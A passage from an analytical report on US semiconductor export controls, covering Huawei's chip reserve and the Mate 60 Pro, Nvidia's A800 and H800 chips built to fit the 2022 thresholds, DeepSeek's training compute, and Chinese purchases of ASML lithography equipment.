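The formula for how long a stock lasts also works when use is falling. If a company halves its use every year, g is 0.5, and one year's stock lasts ln(1 − 0.693)/(−0.693) = 1.7 years, or about 20 months instead of 12, but only because the company is selling less.

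Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent in 2021, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, 88 percent fewer than in 2019. Part of the fall came from Huawei's sale of Honor, which went on making phones under new owners. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS never put Honor on the Entity List, so Honor could work with American suppliers again.

Google also contributed to the fall by withdrawing its apps from new Huawei phones after the May 2019 listing, which made the phones much less attractive outside China. By the last quarter of 2020, before Counterpoint expected Huawei's chips to run out, the company's phone shipments abroad had already fallen 41 percent from a year earlier.

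The network business did much better. Group revenue rose slightly in 2022, to 642.3 billion yuan, according to TelecomTV's *Huawei’s profits slump as it ups its R&D spending*. So the company had stopped shrinking before it had a Chinese-made chip for its 5G phones. The reserve probably helped, since it kept base stations in production while Chinese operators built their 5G networks.

Huawei's accounts can't show when particular chips ran out. The value of its raw materials stayed near 90 billion yuan until the end of 2022, even though phone chips had become scarce, presumably because Huawei was replacing used stock with parts it could still buy. The first clear fall, of 16 percent, came in 2023.

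### The Mate 60 Pro and the recovery

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a processor designed by HiSilicon and made in China by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). SMIC used a 7-nanometre process, and TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018. The phone went on sale almost three years after the September 2020 deadline. If the phone reserve ran out in mid-2021, it covered less than a third of that period. The base-station reserve covered at least 15 months, and more if Huawei really had two years' supply.

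According to Fortune (2024), Huawei sold 1.6 million Mate 60 Pros in six weeks, and its phone shipments in the first quarter of 2024 rose 70 percent from a year earlier to 11.7 million. Even at that rate, Huawei would ship 47 million phones a year, a fifth of its 2019 total.

Huawei may have used some old stock in the new phone. The phone's memory chips came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the controls and was investigating how Huawei got them. Huawei had bought about $8.1 billion of South Korean memory a year before the controls, so leftover chips are a plausible source, though a middleman could also have supplied them. The main processor was new, however, so Huawei could not have made the phone from its reserve alone.

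Licences may have helped Huawei as much as the reserve did. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei worth $61 billion, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites. That is more than four times the value of all the raw materials Huawei held at the end of 2020. A licence doesn't prove that a sale took place, and BIS mostly approved less advanced chips. But the licences let Huawei use its reserve for the chips it couldn't buy.

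The Mate 60 Pro depended most on SMIC's access to foreign equipment. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but the strictest licensing policy covered only items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Most machines that make those chips can also make older ones, so the policy blocked very little. SMIC had also been buying machines ahead of the controls, and by early 2020 it was working on the process used for the Mate 60 Pro. CSIS thinks HiSilicon probably designed the phone's chip with pirated American software.

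The reserve may have helped indirectly, because sales of network equipment brought in money while HiSilicon's engineers kept working. This seems likely, since the new chip was at least as good as Western designs of the same generation. But Huawei also had income from licensed parts and from selling businesses, including a gain of 57.4 billion yuan in 2021, so the reserve can explain only part of how it kept the design team together.

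### What an earlier or broader rule would have changed

BIS applied the 2019 listing immediately, but it was too narrow to stop Huawei from legally buying foreign-made chips for another year or more. If BIS had issued the same listing six months earlier, Huawei would have had a smaller reserve at the time, but it could then have built the reserve up through these purchases.

A rule as broad as that of August 2020 would have had a much larger effect if it had been issued without notice in May 2019. Nikkei reported at the time that Huawei had six to twelve months' stock of key parts and about three months' stock of less important ones, according to Notebookcheck. Yicai Global's *Huawei Chip Stocks Will Last Over One Year* reported that the head of HiSilicon told staff the chip reserve would last at least a year. On these figures, Huawei would have run short of important chips around the middle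 of 2020, about a year before it actually ran short of chips for phones. The effect on base stations would have been greater, because TSMC had not yet greatly increased production. Huawei would have had trouble supplying Chinese operators in 2021, when in fact it had plenty of chips.

If the May 2020 rule had taken effect immediately, Huawei would have lost the chips that TSMC was already producing for it, but could still have bought ready-made chips until August. To stop both, BIS would have had to issue the August rule in May.

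None of these changes would have done much to prevent the Mate 60 Pro. Its processor depended on SMIC's machines and experience, which the chip rules did not restrict. An earlier shortage might even have led Huawei to turn to SMIC sooner. Delaying the phone would have required earlier and broader controls on equipment.

In May 2019, officials could have seen that a broad rule might be needed, because they knew that Huawei designed its own chips and had them made abroad. It had been selling phones with 7-nanometre processors from TSMC since 2018. But the listing was originally meant to punish Huawei for violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing justice, and the security concerns were about its network equipment. The Commerce Department concluded only in May 2020 that Huawei was using its own chip designs to get around the listing. A ban on nearly all advanced chips would have been hard to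 justify as punishment for the sanctions violations and obstruction, though easier to justify on grounds of network security.

The broad rule would also have cost suppliers more. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, and half-finished chips made to its designs would have had few other buyers. South Korean memory makers stood to lose about $10 billion in sales over the extra 15 months, although they could have sold some of that memory elsewhere. More than a third of Huawei's 92 core suppliers were American. Most of these companies lost business in 2020 anyway, so an earlier rule would mainly have caused those losses sooner and given them less time to adjust.

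BIS could have blocked chips for new Huawei products while keeping the temporary licence for existing telephone networks. A complete ban on support could have left operators without repairs or software updates, and Huawei says it has helped build more than 1,500 networks, serving over three billion people. Under the narrower ban, operators still building with Huawei equipment would have had to wait or switch suppliers, and China's three big state-owned operators would have faced much of that disruption.

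## Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, 2022 to 2023

The Huawei controls applied to one company, but in October 2022 BIS restricted a class of AI chips for every buyer in China. Within weeks, Nvidia had a version for Chinese customers that needed no licence. Chinese companies bought roughly 240,000 such chips over the next year, and DeepSeek used some of them to train the model that in January 2025 led many people to doubt the controls. CSIS reports evidence of significant stockpiling in this period, but a flaw in the rule explains more of the buying.

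### Two tests joined by "and"

Under the October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its processing power, on a measure BIS later named TPP, had to reach 4,800. Its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with chips other than its memory, had to reach 600 gigabytes a second.

The second test made sense because chips that train a large model together keep exchanging results, and a slow link leaves them waiting. The test also avoided restricting powerful gaming chips, which people rarely link together in large numbers.

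But a chip that failed either test was free of the control, so Nvidia had to change only one thing. It left the processors alone and slowed the link:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 300–400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 300–400 | No |

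Published figures for the slowed links differ, but all are far below 600. CSIS gives 400 for the A800 and 300 for the H800, while Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* gives 300 for the A800.

BIS had set both thresholds almost exactly at the level of the A100, whose link runs at 600 GB/s and whose TPP is 4 percent over the line. A chip with even a slightly slower link therefore needed no licence. This worked badly, because the H800 could be exported without a licence despite having more than three times the processing power of the A100, which required one.

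The slower link made little difference to buyers. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) described the performance of such chips in real AI applications as nearly identical to that of the originals. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS later concluded that the chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

Sales to China resumed quickly. BIS had stopped the A100 and H100 by letter in August 2022 and codified those letters in its October rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, dates the first A800 shipments to that October and the first H800 shipments to late 2022, though the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* implies that the H800 launched around March 2023. Intel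 also released a cut-down processor for China, and AMD was considering one, according to Rhodium Group's *All In*.

All this was lawful, and some of it was intended. CSIS describes the policy at the time as restricting the most advanced chips while letting American companies keep selling less advanced ones. BIS misjudged how much less advanced those chips would be.

### What Chinese companies ordered and what they received

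Press reports in 2023 mostly gave the value of orders, which is a poor guide to how many chips arrived. *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips to power AI* (Inquirer, 2023) cites an August Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023 and $4 billion of processors for 2024. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that orders for 2024 exceeded $5 billion by the time of the October ban. The two reports overlap, so their totals can't be added.

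For deliveries, the best figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses to count China's chips. Multiplying them by Epoch AI's price ranges, $10,000 to $15,000 for an A800 and $25,000 to $35,000 for an H800, gives the last row of this table:

| | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by August 2023 for delivery in 2023 | about 100,000 A800s | $1 billion |
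| Ordered by August 2023 for delivery in 2024 | not specified | $4 billion |
| Ordered by October 2023 for delivery in 2024 | not specified | over $5 billion |
| Delivered before the October 2023 ban (estimate) | 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s | $4.1–5.9 billion |

Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from Nvidia's revenue and the same prices, so the total value is more certain than the count. Patel and colleagues also wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of units.

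The deliveries had the computing power of about 155,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that China's A100 purchases in the two years before the controls equalled about 62,000 H100s. So Chinese companies legally bought about two and a half times as much Nvidia compute in the first year of the controls as in the previous two years combined.

Buyers had warning of tighter controls, which gave them time to stockpile. Nvidia's finance chief argued publicly against further restrictions in June 2023, and by August Data Center Dynamics was linking A800 orders to fears of a new rule. Patel and colleagues called the ban long rumoured, and their forecasts had for months assumed one in the last quarter of the year. A cautious buyer could have expected it from the A800's launch, since Nvidia had clearly designed the chip around the existing rule. The warning period was therefore at least four months, counting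 from June, and arguably eleven, counting from the launch.

But companies everywhere were rushing to buy AI chips in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. ByteDance alone ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia processors in part of 2023, roughly what the whole Chinese market had ordered in 2022, according to Chinese media cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs* (2023). Nvidia's worldwide revenue from AI computing also rose from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion between its 2023 and 2024 financial years, which makes ByteDance's buying look less like panic. Nvidia made a similar point about the August orders, telling Qian (2023), in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, that internet companies spend billions a year on data centres and often order many months ahead. Nvidia had an interest in making the orders look routine, but its explanation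 fits the figures.

Limited supply also restricted how many chips Chinese buyers could stockpile. Epoch AI notes reports of a widespread H100 shortage in 2023, and other customers were competing for Nvidia's output. The clearest sign of buying earlier than planned was Nvidia's attempt to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the ban took effect.

### The October 2023 rule

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, kept the threshold of 4,800 and added the density thresholds. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either kind of limit, as BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explains. CSIS describes the change as a cut from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower figure applied only to chips with a high enough density. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered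 in China, which stopped them from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

The breadth of the new rule surprised the market. Patel and colleagues wrote that many suppliers in Taiwan had expected to keep shipping another Nvidia data-centre chip, the L40S, after the A800 and H800 were banned, but the rule covered it too. Buyers who had foreseen a ban on only the A800 and H800 had less reason to stock up on the L40S.

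Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October that the rule would take effect after thirty days. On 23 October the US government told the company that the controls applied immediately to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The affected chips were the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

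The decision cut the grace period from about a month to six days. At the previous year's average pace, China would have received about 16,000 more chips, worth $300 million to $400 million, in the 25 days removed. The real number could have been higher, because Nvidia was trying to ship early, or lower, because it had few chips to spare. Either way, the shorter grace period stopped some purchases at little cost to Nvidia. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that Nvidia's finance chief expected no meaningful near-term effect on results, given demand elsewhere.

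### Reserves and rationing

Tencent told investors in November 2023 that it had "one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China". Toh reports in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* that its president, Martin Lau, said the company had been the first to order H800s and could keep developing its Hunyuan model for at least "a couple of generations". Lau was reassuring shareholders, and a generation of models has no fixed length. He also acknowledged that Tencent would keep most of its best chips for training and that the ban could limit its ability to resell computing to other customers.

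Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, told Bloomberg that month that the company had enough chips for about 18 months. It began buying early in 2023 and borrowed from Lee's investment firm because, Lee said, "we felt we had to". If 01.AI had planned to double its purchases every year, an 18-month reserve would have had to equal 2.6 years of purchases at the starting rate. A young company would have struggled to pay for that itself, which fits Lee's account of borrowing.

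By June 2024 several Chinese companies were short of computing power. *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) summarised a report by The Information that the video platform Kuaishou had limited access to a test version of Kling, a video generator it had trained on chips such as the A800. Moonshot AI had warned users of its chatbot about shortages at peak hours, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had told corporate customers with heavy needs to wait.

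Tencent and 01.AI were talking mainly about developing models, while the rationing affected people using them, so the two accounts are consistent. A company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between these uses, and Lau had already said Tencent would put development first. The stock therefore protected research better than sales. Rationing alone is weak evidence that the controls worked, though, since a popular new AI service can outgrow its capacity in any country. More direct evidence came in November 2023, when Alibaba abandoned a plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed the export controls.

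### DeepSeek as evidence

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer, released a model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. V3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models on some tasks, at a much lower reported cost. After R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent.

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model that caused the alarm, took 2,788,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on H800s. Greg Allen cited this figure in testimony to Congress, along with an assumed price of $2 an hour, which gives a total of $5.6 million. Spread over two months, the run would have needed about 1,900 chips, less than 2 percent of the H800s that China had bought.

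The final run was only part of DeepSeek's computing, however. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. These were a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker, still legal H20s. He guessed that the major American developers had two to three times as many. Companies use the extra chips to test ideas and to train models they never release.

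Nobody outside DeepSeek has confirmed the total, as Amodei acknowledged. He inferred that the H800s had probably arrived before the ban and that any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia, however, said DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls. The Institute for Progress says V3 and R1 were largely trained on Nvidia chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s.

According to Greg Allen, critics of the controls concluded from V3 that the controls had failed to hold back Chinese AI and that developers don't need huge numbers of advanced chips. He saw some merit in the first conclusion but thought the second was wrong.

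The two conclusions also conflict as arguments about stockpiling. If a good model needs only a few chips, it hardly matters that DeepSeek got H800s before the ban. But if chips do matter, the H800s helped DeepSeek, and its success doesn't prove that a tighter control would have been useless.

Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what one should expect. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older. He credited DeepSeek's engineers with real advances, including better use of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. But he argued that building far more capable AI would take millions of chips, and that export controls had never been meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands.

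This is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant. Amodei was less convincing when he treated DeepSeek's mix of chips as proof that the controls were "working and adapting". The H800s were in a Chinese data centre because BIS had left a gap, which it closed after the chips had shipped. Amodei also ran a competitor of DeepSeek, and V3 could not confirm his forecast about millions of chips.

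By late 2024, DeepSeek probably could have trained V3 without H800s. Nvidia had been shipping the H20 since February of that year. The H20 does about 15 percent as many operations per second as the H800, so around 13,000 of them could have done the same arithmetic in two months. DeepSeek would have had a harder time in 2023, when there was no H20 and its engineers were still building up the experience behind V3. The H800s therefore mattered most for the work that came before V3, which outsiders know least about.

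The chips also stayed useful after V3. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* finds that earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. But according to Wccftech's *Like Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea*, Amodei later said that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had publicly admitted falling behind for lack of Nvidia chips.

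### Was the rule late or badly drawn?

Issuing the same rule earlier would have done little to restrict the A800 and H800. BIS had already blocked the A100 and H100 when it published the thresholds, and the A800 was legal to export from the start. If BIS had issued the rule in April 2022, Chinese companies would have bought fewer A100s, but Nvidia could have started slowing the links between its chips to comply six months sooner.

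BIS could have stopped these sales altogether with a broader rule that dropped the interconnect condition and kept the limit of 4,800, as it did a year later. It would then have needed another way to exempt gaming chips, such as treating data centre chips separately, which it did in 2023.

Chinese buyers had few good substitutes at the time. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei's Ascend 910B, the main domestic alternative, went into production only in early 2024. Smuggling would have replaced some of the lost chips. ChinaTalk thinks smuggling became important only from 2024 because buyers could get powerful chips legally until then, so an earlier ban would probably have started it sooner. ChinaTalk cites a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. A broader first rule would therefore have kept out the equivalent of fewer than 155,000 H100s, but most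 likely still a large number.

Speed also mattered after the rule was in place, because BIS took a year to fix the threshold. It could have sent Nvidia a letter about the A800 in November 2022, as it had about the A100 that August. If the Institute for Progress is right about when the H800 went on sale, even a letter in March 2023 would have stopped most of the H800s, which made up three-quarters of the computing power that China gained. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later promised this kind of response, saying that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

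So the bad threshold caused the loss, and the slow correction made it much larger. Stockpiling contributed less, because most of these purchases would have made sense even to a Chinese company that expected no further controls.

### Does haste produce bad thresholds?

Critics say that officials who write rules in a hurry will make mistakes like this one, and that pressing them to move faster will produce more. The October 2022 rule showed some signs of haste. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) predicted "total chaos for a while" and noted that rule-writers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been hard to reach for two weeks. One commenter told BIS that it had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule. The complaints about how to calculate processing power arose partly because BIS had never defined "operations". BIS also admitted that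 it had imposed one set of technology controls by accident.

A few more weeks of checking might have caught these slips. The interconnect test, however, was a deliberate choice. BIS had spent about half a year on the rule, so it had time to consider what would happen if a designer lowered only one of the two numbers, and it could have done so without forecasting future technology.

Public comments before the rule took effect might have helped, but BIS could not have relied on them, because Nvidia understood the gap best and had good reason to keep quiet about it. When BIS did take comments, the only one on interconnect speed in its discussion of the chip thresholds asked how to calculate that speed. BIS had also invited views on whether "a broader or different scope of control" was needed, which suggests that it regarded the first version as provisional, but it left that version in force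 for a year.

More time did not produce a rule without gaps either. BIS had twelve months of experience and 43 sets of comments when it rewrote the thresholds in 2023. Patel and colleagues, who had seen how Nvidia got around the first rule, concluded that Nvidia had "no way to really game" the second. Within four months, Nvidia was shipping the H20, which complied with the new thresholds.

That weakens the case for slow drafting, but it also limits what a broader rule can achieve. Dropping one condition in 2022 would have blocked the A800 and H800, but Nvidia would then have looked for the best chip it could sell under the new limit. In 2023 BIS tried to address such redesigns by adding a range below the main thresholds, which CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* calls a "gray zone". Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting a chip in that range to China, and the government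 had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. A similar requirement in 2022 could have alerted officials to the A800 before the first shipment. However, the requirement covers only chips inside the range, and the H20 fell just below it.

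## Chipmaking equipment, 2022 to 2024

Controls on Nvidia's chips achieve little if Chinese companies can make good substitutes, so BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022. But Japanese and Dutch companies also sell this equipment, and their governments took most of another year to follow. Chinese purchases from the Dutch toolmaker ASML rose from about €2.3 billion in 2022 to €8.9 billion in 2024. The delay probably explains only a small part of that rise, because most of the machines were still legal to sell to China after all three governments had acted.

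### How older machines make advanced chips

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. In July 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for EUV equipment bound for SMIC, according to Reuters reporting that CSIS cites. SMIC therefore relies on the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV). The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

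The closest spacing of lines that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

spacing = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. It is 1.35 for the best immersion machines and 0.33 for most EUV machines, so the smallest line spacing they can print in one exposure is about 71 and 20 nanometres, respectively. The "7" in "7-nanometre chip" is the name of a generation, not a measurement. The tightest lines on such a chip are about 40 nanometres apart, which is too fine for one immersion exposure.

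Multipatterning gets around this limit. The factory prints every second line, shifts the pattern by half the distance between them and prints the lines in between, reducing the spacing to about 36 nanometres. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and SMIC was selling its own by July 2022. Each extra pass needs more etching, coating and measuring, and a small misalignment can ruin the chip. Multipatterned chips therefore cost more, and fewer of them work.

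Chipmaking machines are an even more durable stockpile than their long working lives suggest, because a lithography machine can make chips with finer features as its owner's engineers improve, while an AI chip never gets faster. Chinese toolmakers can also take machines apart and copy them. The main weakness of a machine stockpile is upkeep. ASML earned €6.5 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2024, compared with €21.8 billion from new machines (ASML, 2025).

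### When each government acted

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Equipment controls apply on the day of release |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licence requirement for the better immersion machines |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | ASML can no longer ship those machines to China |
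| December 2024 | United States | More types of machine, a wider foreign direct product rule and 140 more organisations on the Entity List |

ASML could keep shipping under existing licences until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024 the Dutch government revoked the licences for two ASML models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024). Chinese buyers therefore had almost 15 months between the American rule and the end of Dutch deliveries. They could have expected Dutch controls even before the American rule, because the American and Dutch governments had been discussing equipment since January 2021.

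The Dutch cut-off covered the NXT:2000i and more advanced machines. ASML could still sell the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to China, though not to plants making advanced chips, according to TrendForce.

Buyers had two warnings before the US package of export controls in December 2024. US officials had said since 2022 that they would update the controls every year. On 17 July 2024, four and a half months before the package came out, MNI (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that Washington was considering using the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker.

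### What Chinese companies bought

The table below gives China's share of ASML's sales of new machines. ASML reported the shares for the second half of 2024. The earlier shares come from Counterpoint Research and Techzine's *ASML sells huge amount of chip machines to China*, and the later ones from Vifflin, writing for Reuters, and The Edge Singapore. The value of sales to China is each share multiplied by the worldwide sales in ASML's *Summary US GAAP Consolidated Statements of Operations* and its later quarterly accounts. The figure for the first quarter of 2024 is the year's total minus the other quarters, and the figure for early 2023 is calculated the same way.

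| Period | China's share | Value (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, average quarter | 15% | 0.6 |
| January–September 2023, average quarter | 26% | 1.4 |
| October–December 2023 | 39% | 2.2 |
| January–March 2024 | about 48% | 1.9 |
| April–June 2024 | 49% | 2.3 |
| July–September 2024 | 47% | 2.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 27% | 1.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 27% | 1.5 |
| April–June 2025 | 27% | |
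| July–September 2025 | 42% | |

China's share of ASML's sales makes its buying look more erratic than it was. China spent about €1.9 billion in both the first and last quarters of 2024, but its share fell from 48 percent to 27 percent because ASML's sales elsewhere more than doubled. China's purchases peaked in value in the third quarter of 2024, then fell 44 percent over the next two quarters.

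These figures are based on delivery address, so they include foreign-owned factories in China. They exclude EUV machines, assuming that ASML shipped none to China. On that assumption, China accounted for half of ASML's non-EUV sales in 2023 and two-thirds in 2024.

Other suppliers saw similar growth. Patel put China's share of purchases from the major equipment companies at around 30 percent before the October 2022 rule and in the high 40s afterward, peaking at 49 percent for some companies. Chinese customs data also suggest that buyers rushed to import equipment before the Dutch licences ended. Imports of Dutch lithography equipment in November 2023 were worth 1,050 percent more than a year earlier, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Evertiq. One month is weak evidence, though, because a few expensive machines can multiply the total.

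### Stockpiling or ordinary expansion?

CSIS thinks the growth most likely happened because Chinese companies expected more controls and bought early. But it also reports that the Chinese revenue of the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016. That trend began before the ZTE controls of 2018, so at least part of the growth must be ordinary expansion. CSIS thinks China would probably have expanded its chip production massively whatever the US government did.

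ASML offered another explanation for 2023. In a statement quoted by TechPowerUp, Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, wrote that over the previous two years Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered, because ASML couldn't make enough. He said ASML filled those orders in 2023, when other customers delayed theirs. If so, many of the machines that arrived after the October 2022 rule had been ordered before it.

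The customers also included many companies with no obvious interest in AI. Buyers in mid-2024 included small makers of controllers and sensors as well as SMIC, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML has a commercial interest in calling its Chinese sales routine, but there was real demand for ordinary chips.

Greg Allen's estimate that Chinese companies bought three to five years' worth of equipment in advance depends on what they would normally have bought. He gave no calculation, and he also wrote the CSIS analysis, so the two are not independent. ASML's sales allow a rough check for lithography. The next table compares China's purchases in 2023 and 2024 with what it would have bought at three possible "normal" shares of ASML's sales:

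| Normal share | Extra purchases, 2023–2024 | Extra, in years of normal purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | €8.7 billion | 2.7 |
| 20% | €6.5 billion | 1.5 |
| 25% | €4.4 billion | 0.8 |

The 15 percent baseline is China's share of ASML's sales in 2022, which is probably too low because ASML was short of machines that year. In October 2024 ASML forecast a 20 percent share for 2025, and by April 2025 it expected a little over 25 percent. China's extra purchases therefore probably amounted to between one and two years' worth of lithography machines, less than Greg Allen's estimate. This estimate also counts machines bought for real expansion as extra, though Chinese companies may have stockpiled more of other equipment.

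It's also hard to tell older equipment from advanced equipment, because most machines can make both older and advanced chips. SemiAnalysis, in a passage that CSIS quotes, accused SMIC of buying such machines "for 28nm" and using them for 7nm. BIS tried to address this by controlling the more versatile machines only for certain buyers or uses. The approach depends on buyers telling the truth, and industry sources told CSIS that Chinese companies had used shell companies to deceive suppliers.

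Patel gave the example of CXMT, China's leading memory chipmaker. In 2022 BIS restricted equipment for making memory with features of 18 nanometres or less. CXMT had a 17-nanometre process and, according to Patel, simply relabelled it as 18.5.

### Machines waiting for installation

In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. A Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" the next month. CSIS infers that many machines were still uninstalled. Nobody has published a count of these machines, but ASML's Chinese sales fell at the end of 2024, which is consistent with what the executives said.

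A company that stockpiles a machine may need the supplier's help to set it up before it can make chips. Before October 2022, toolmakers helped Chinese customers plan factories, install equipment and fix problems, and sometimes developed advanced manufacturing processes with them. The American rule issued that month ended most of this help for advanced plants. As of November 2024, toolmakers could still legally support plants making older chips, so a company could get help installing a machine at one of those plants and later use it for advanced chips.

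AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* notes that machines already in China would lose performance over time without the suppliers' support. Chinese customers had bought spare parts in advance as well as machines, which would delay the decline, but they had few domestic replacements. CSIS calculates that Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, though the research firm Bernstein puts the figure at 15 percent. Almost all of the equipment they supplied was for older chips.

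The stockpiled machines did more for ordinary chips than for advanced ones. CXMT's capacity grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a DigiTimes report that CSIS cites. SMIC had expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but at the end of 2024 it was still producing only in the low tens of thousands. That was enough for phones such as Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The export controls were one reason output fell short of SMIC's plans, so SMIC evidently had not stockpiled enough of everything it needed.

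CSIS suggests that stockpiling foreign machines temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones, which could explain why Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew more slowly after 2021. It also argues that the stockpile makes it easier for China to become self-sufficient. Both effects are plausible, since a chipmaker with spare foreign machines can wait longer for domestic replacements but has less reason to buy them.

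### Waiting for allies or acting alone

In December 2024, Commerce Secretary Raimondo defended the time BIS had spent on negotiations. In remarks quoted in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, she said she had to "make damn sure" that Chinese companies could not get the same goods from Japanese, South Korean or European suppliers.

Her argument is strongest for lithography, where no American company competes with the Dutch company ASML. Controls on exports from the United States alone barely affect sales of ASML's machines. In etching and coating, American companies do compete with Tokyo Electron and others, so a ban on American machines alone could move the sales to Japan. CSIS names South Korea as a particular concern for some coating machines.

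There is little sign that Chinese buyers replaced American tools with Japanese and Dutch ones on a large scale in 2023, when the American controls were ahead of the Japanese and Dutch ones. Japanese and Dutch toolmakers sold more to China, but so did the American companies. That doesn't rule out substitution for the particular machines that BIS had blocked.

American companies also supplied China from their factories abroad, a leak that is easier to measure. In 2016 their sales of equipment to China were 1.1 times the value of equipment exports from the United States to China. The ratio rose to 1.5 by 2020 and 3.1 by 2024. CSIS attributes much of the increase to companies legally avoiding controls that applied only to exports from the United States. Chinese customers have also begun to ask suppliers to remove US citizens from their supply chains.

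BIS could have closed both gaps with the foreign direct product rule. The December 2024 version covers any machine that contains even one chip made with American equipment, which in practice means nearly every chipmaking machine in the world, including Chinese ones. There was a precedent for using the rule on a large foreign company, since a narrower version made TSMC stop taking Huawei's orders in 2020. Schneider argued that chipmaking machines are too complex for toolmakers to avoid the rule by designing out American technology, as satellite makers did in the 1990s.

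BIS nevertheless exempted companies shipping from countries with equivalent controls, and excluded 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, from some licence requirements. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not among the 33. The wider rule therefore applied to a Japanese company's factory in Malaysia, but usually not to its factories in Japan.

Applying the rule to allies might have bothered them less than one would expect. ASML was threatening to leave the Netherlands in early 2024, and an American rule that applied wherever the company moved would have given it less reason to go. CSIS also suggests that South Korea might prefer to be subject to the American rule, since China would then have less reason to blame it.

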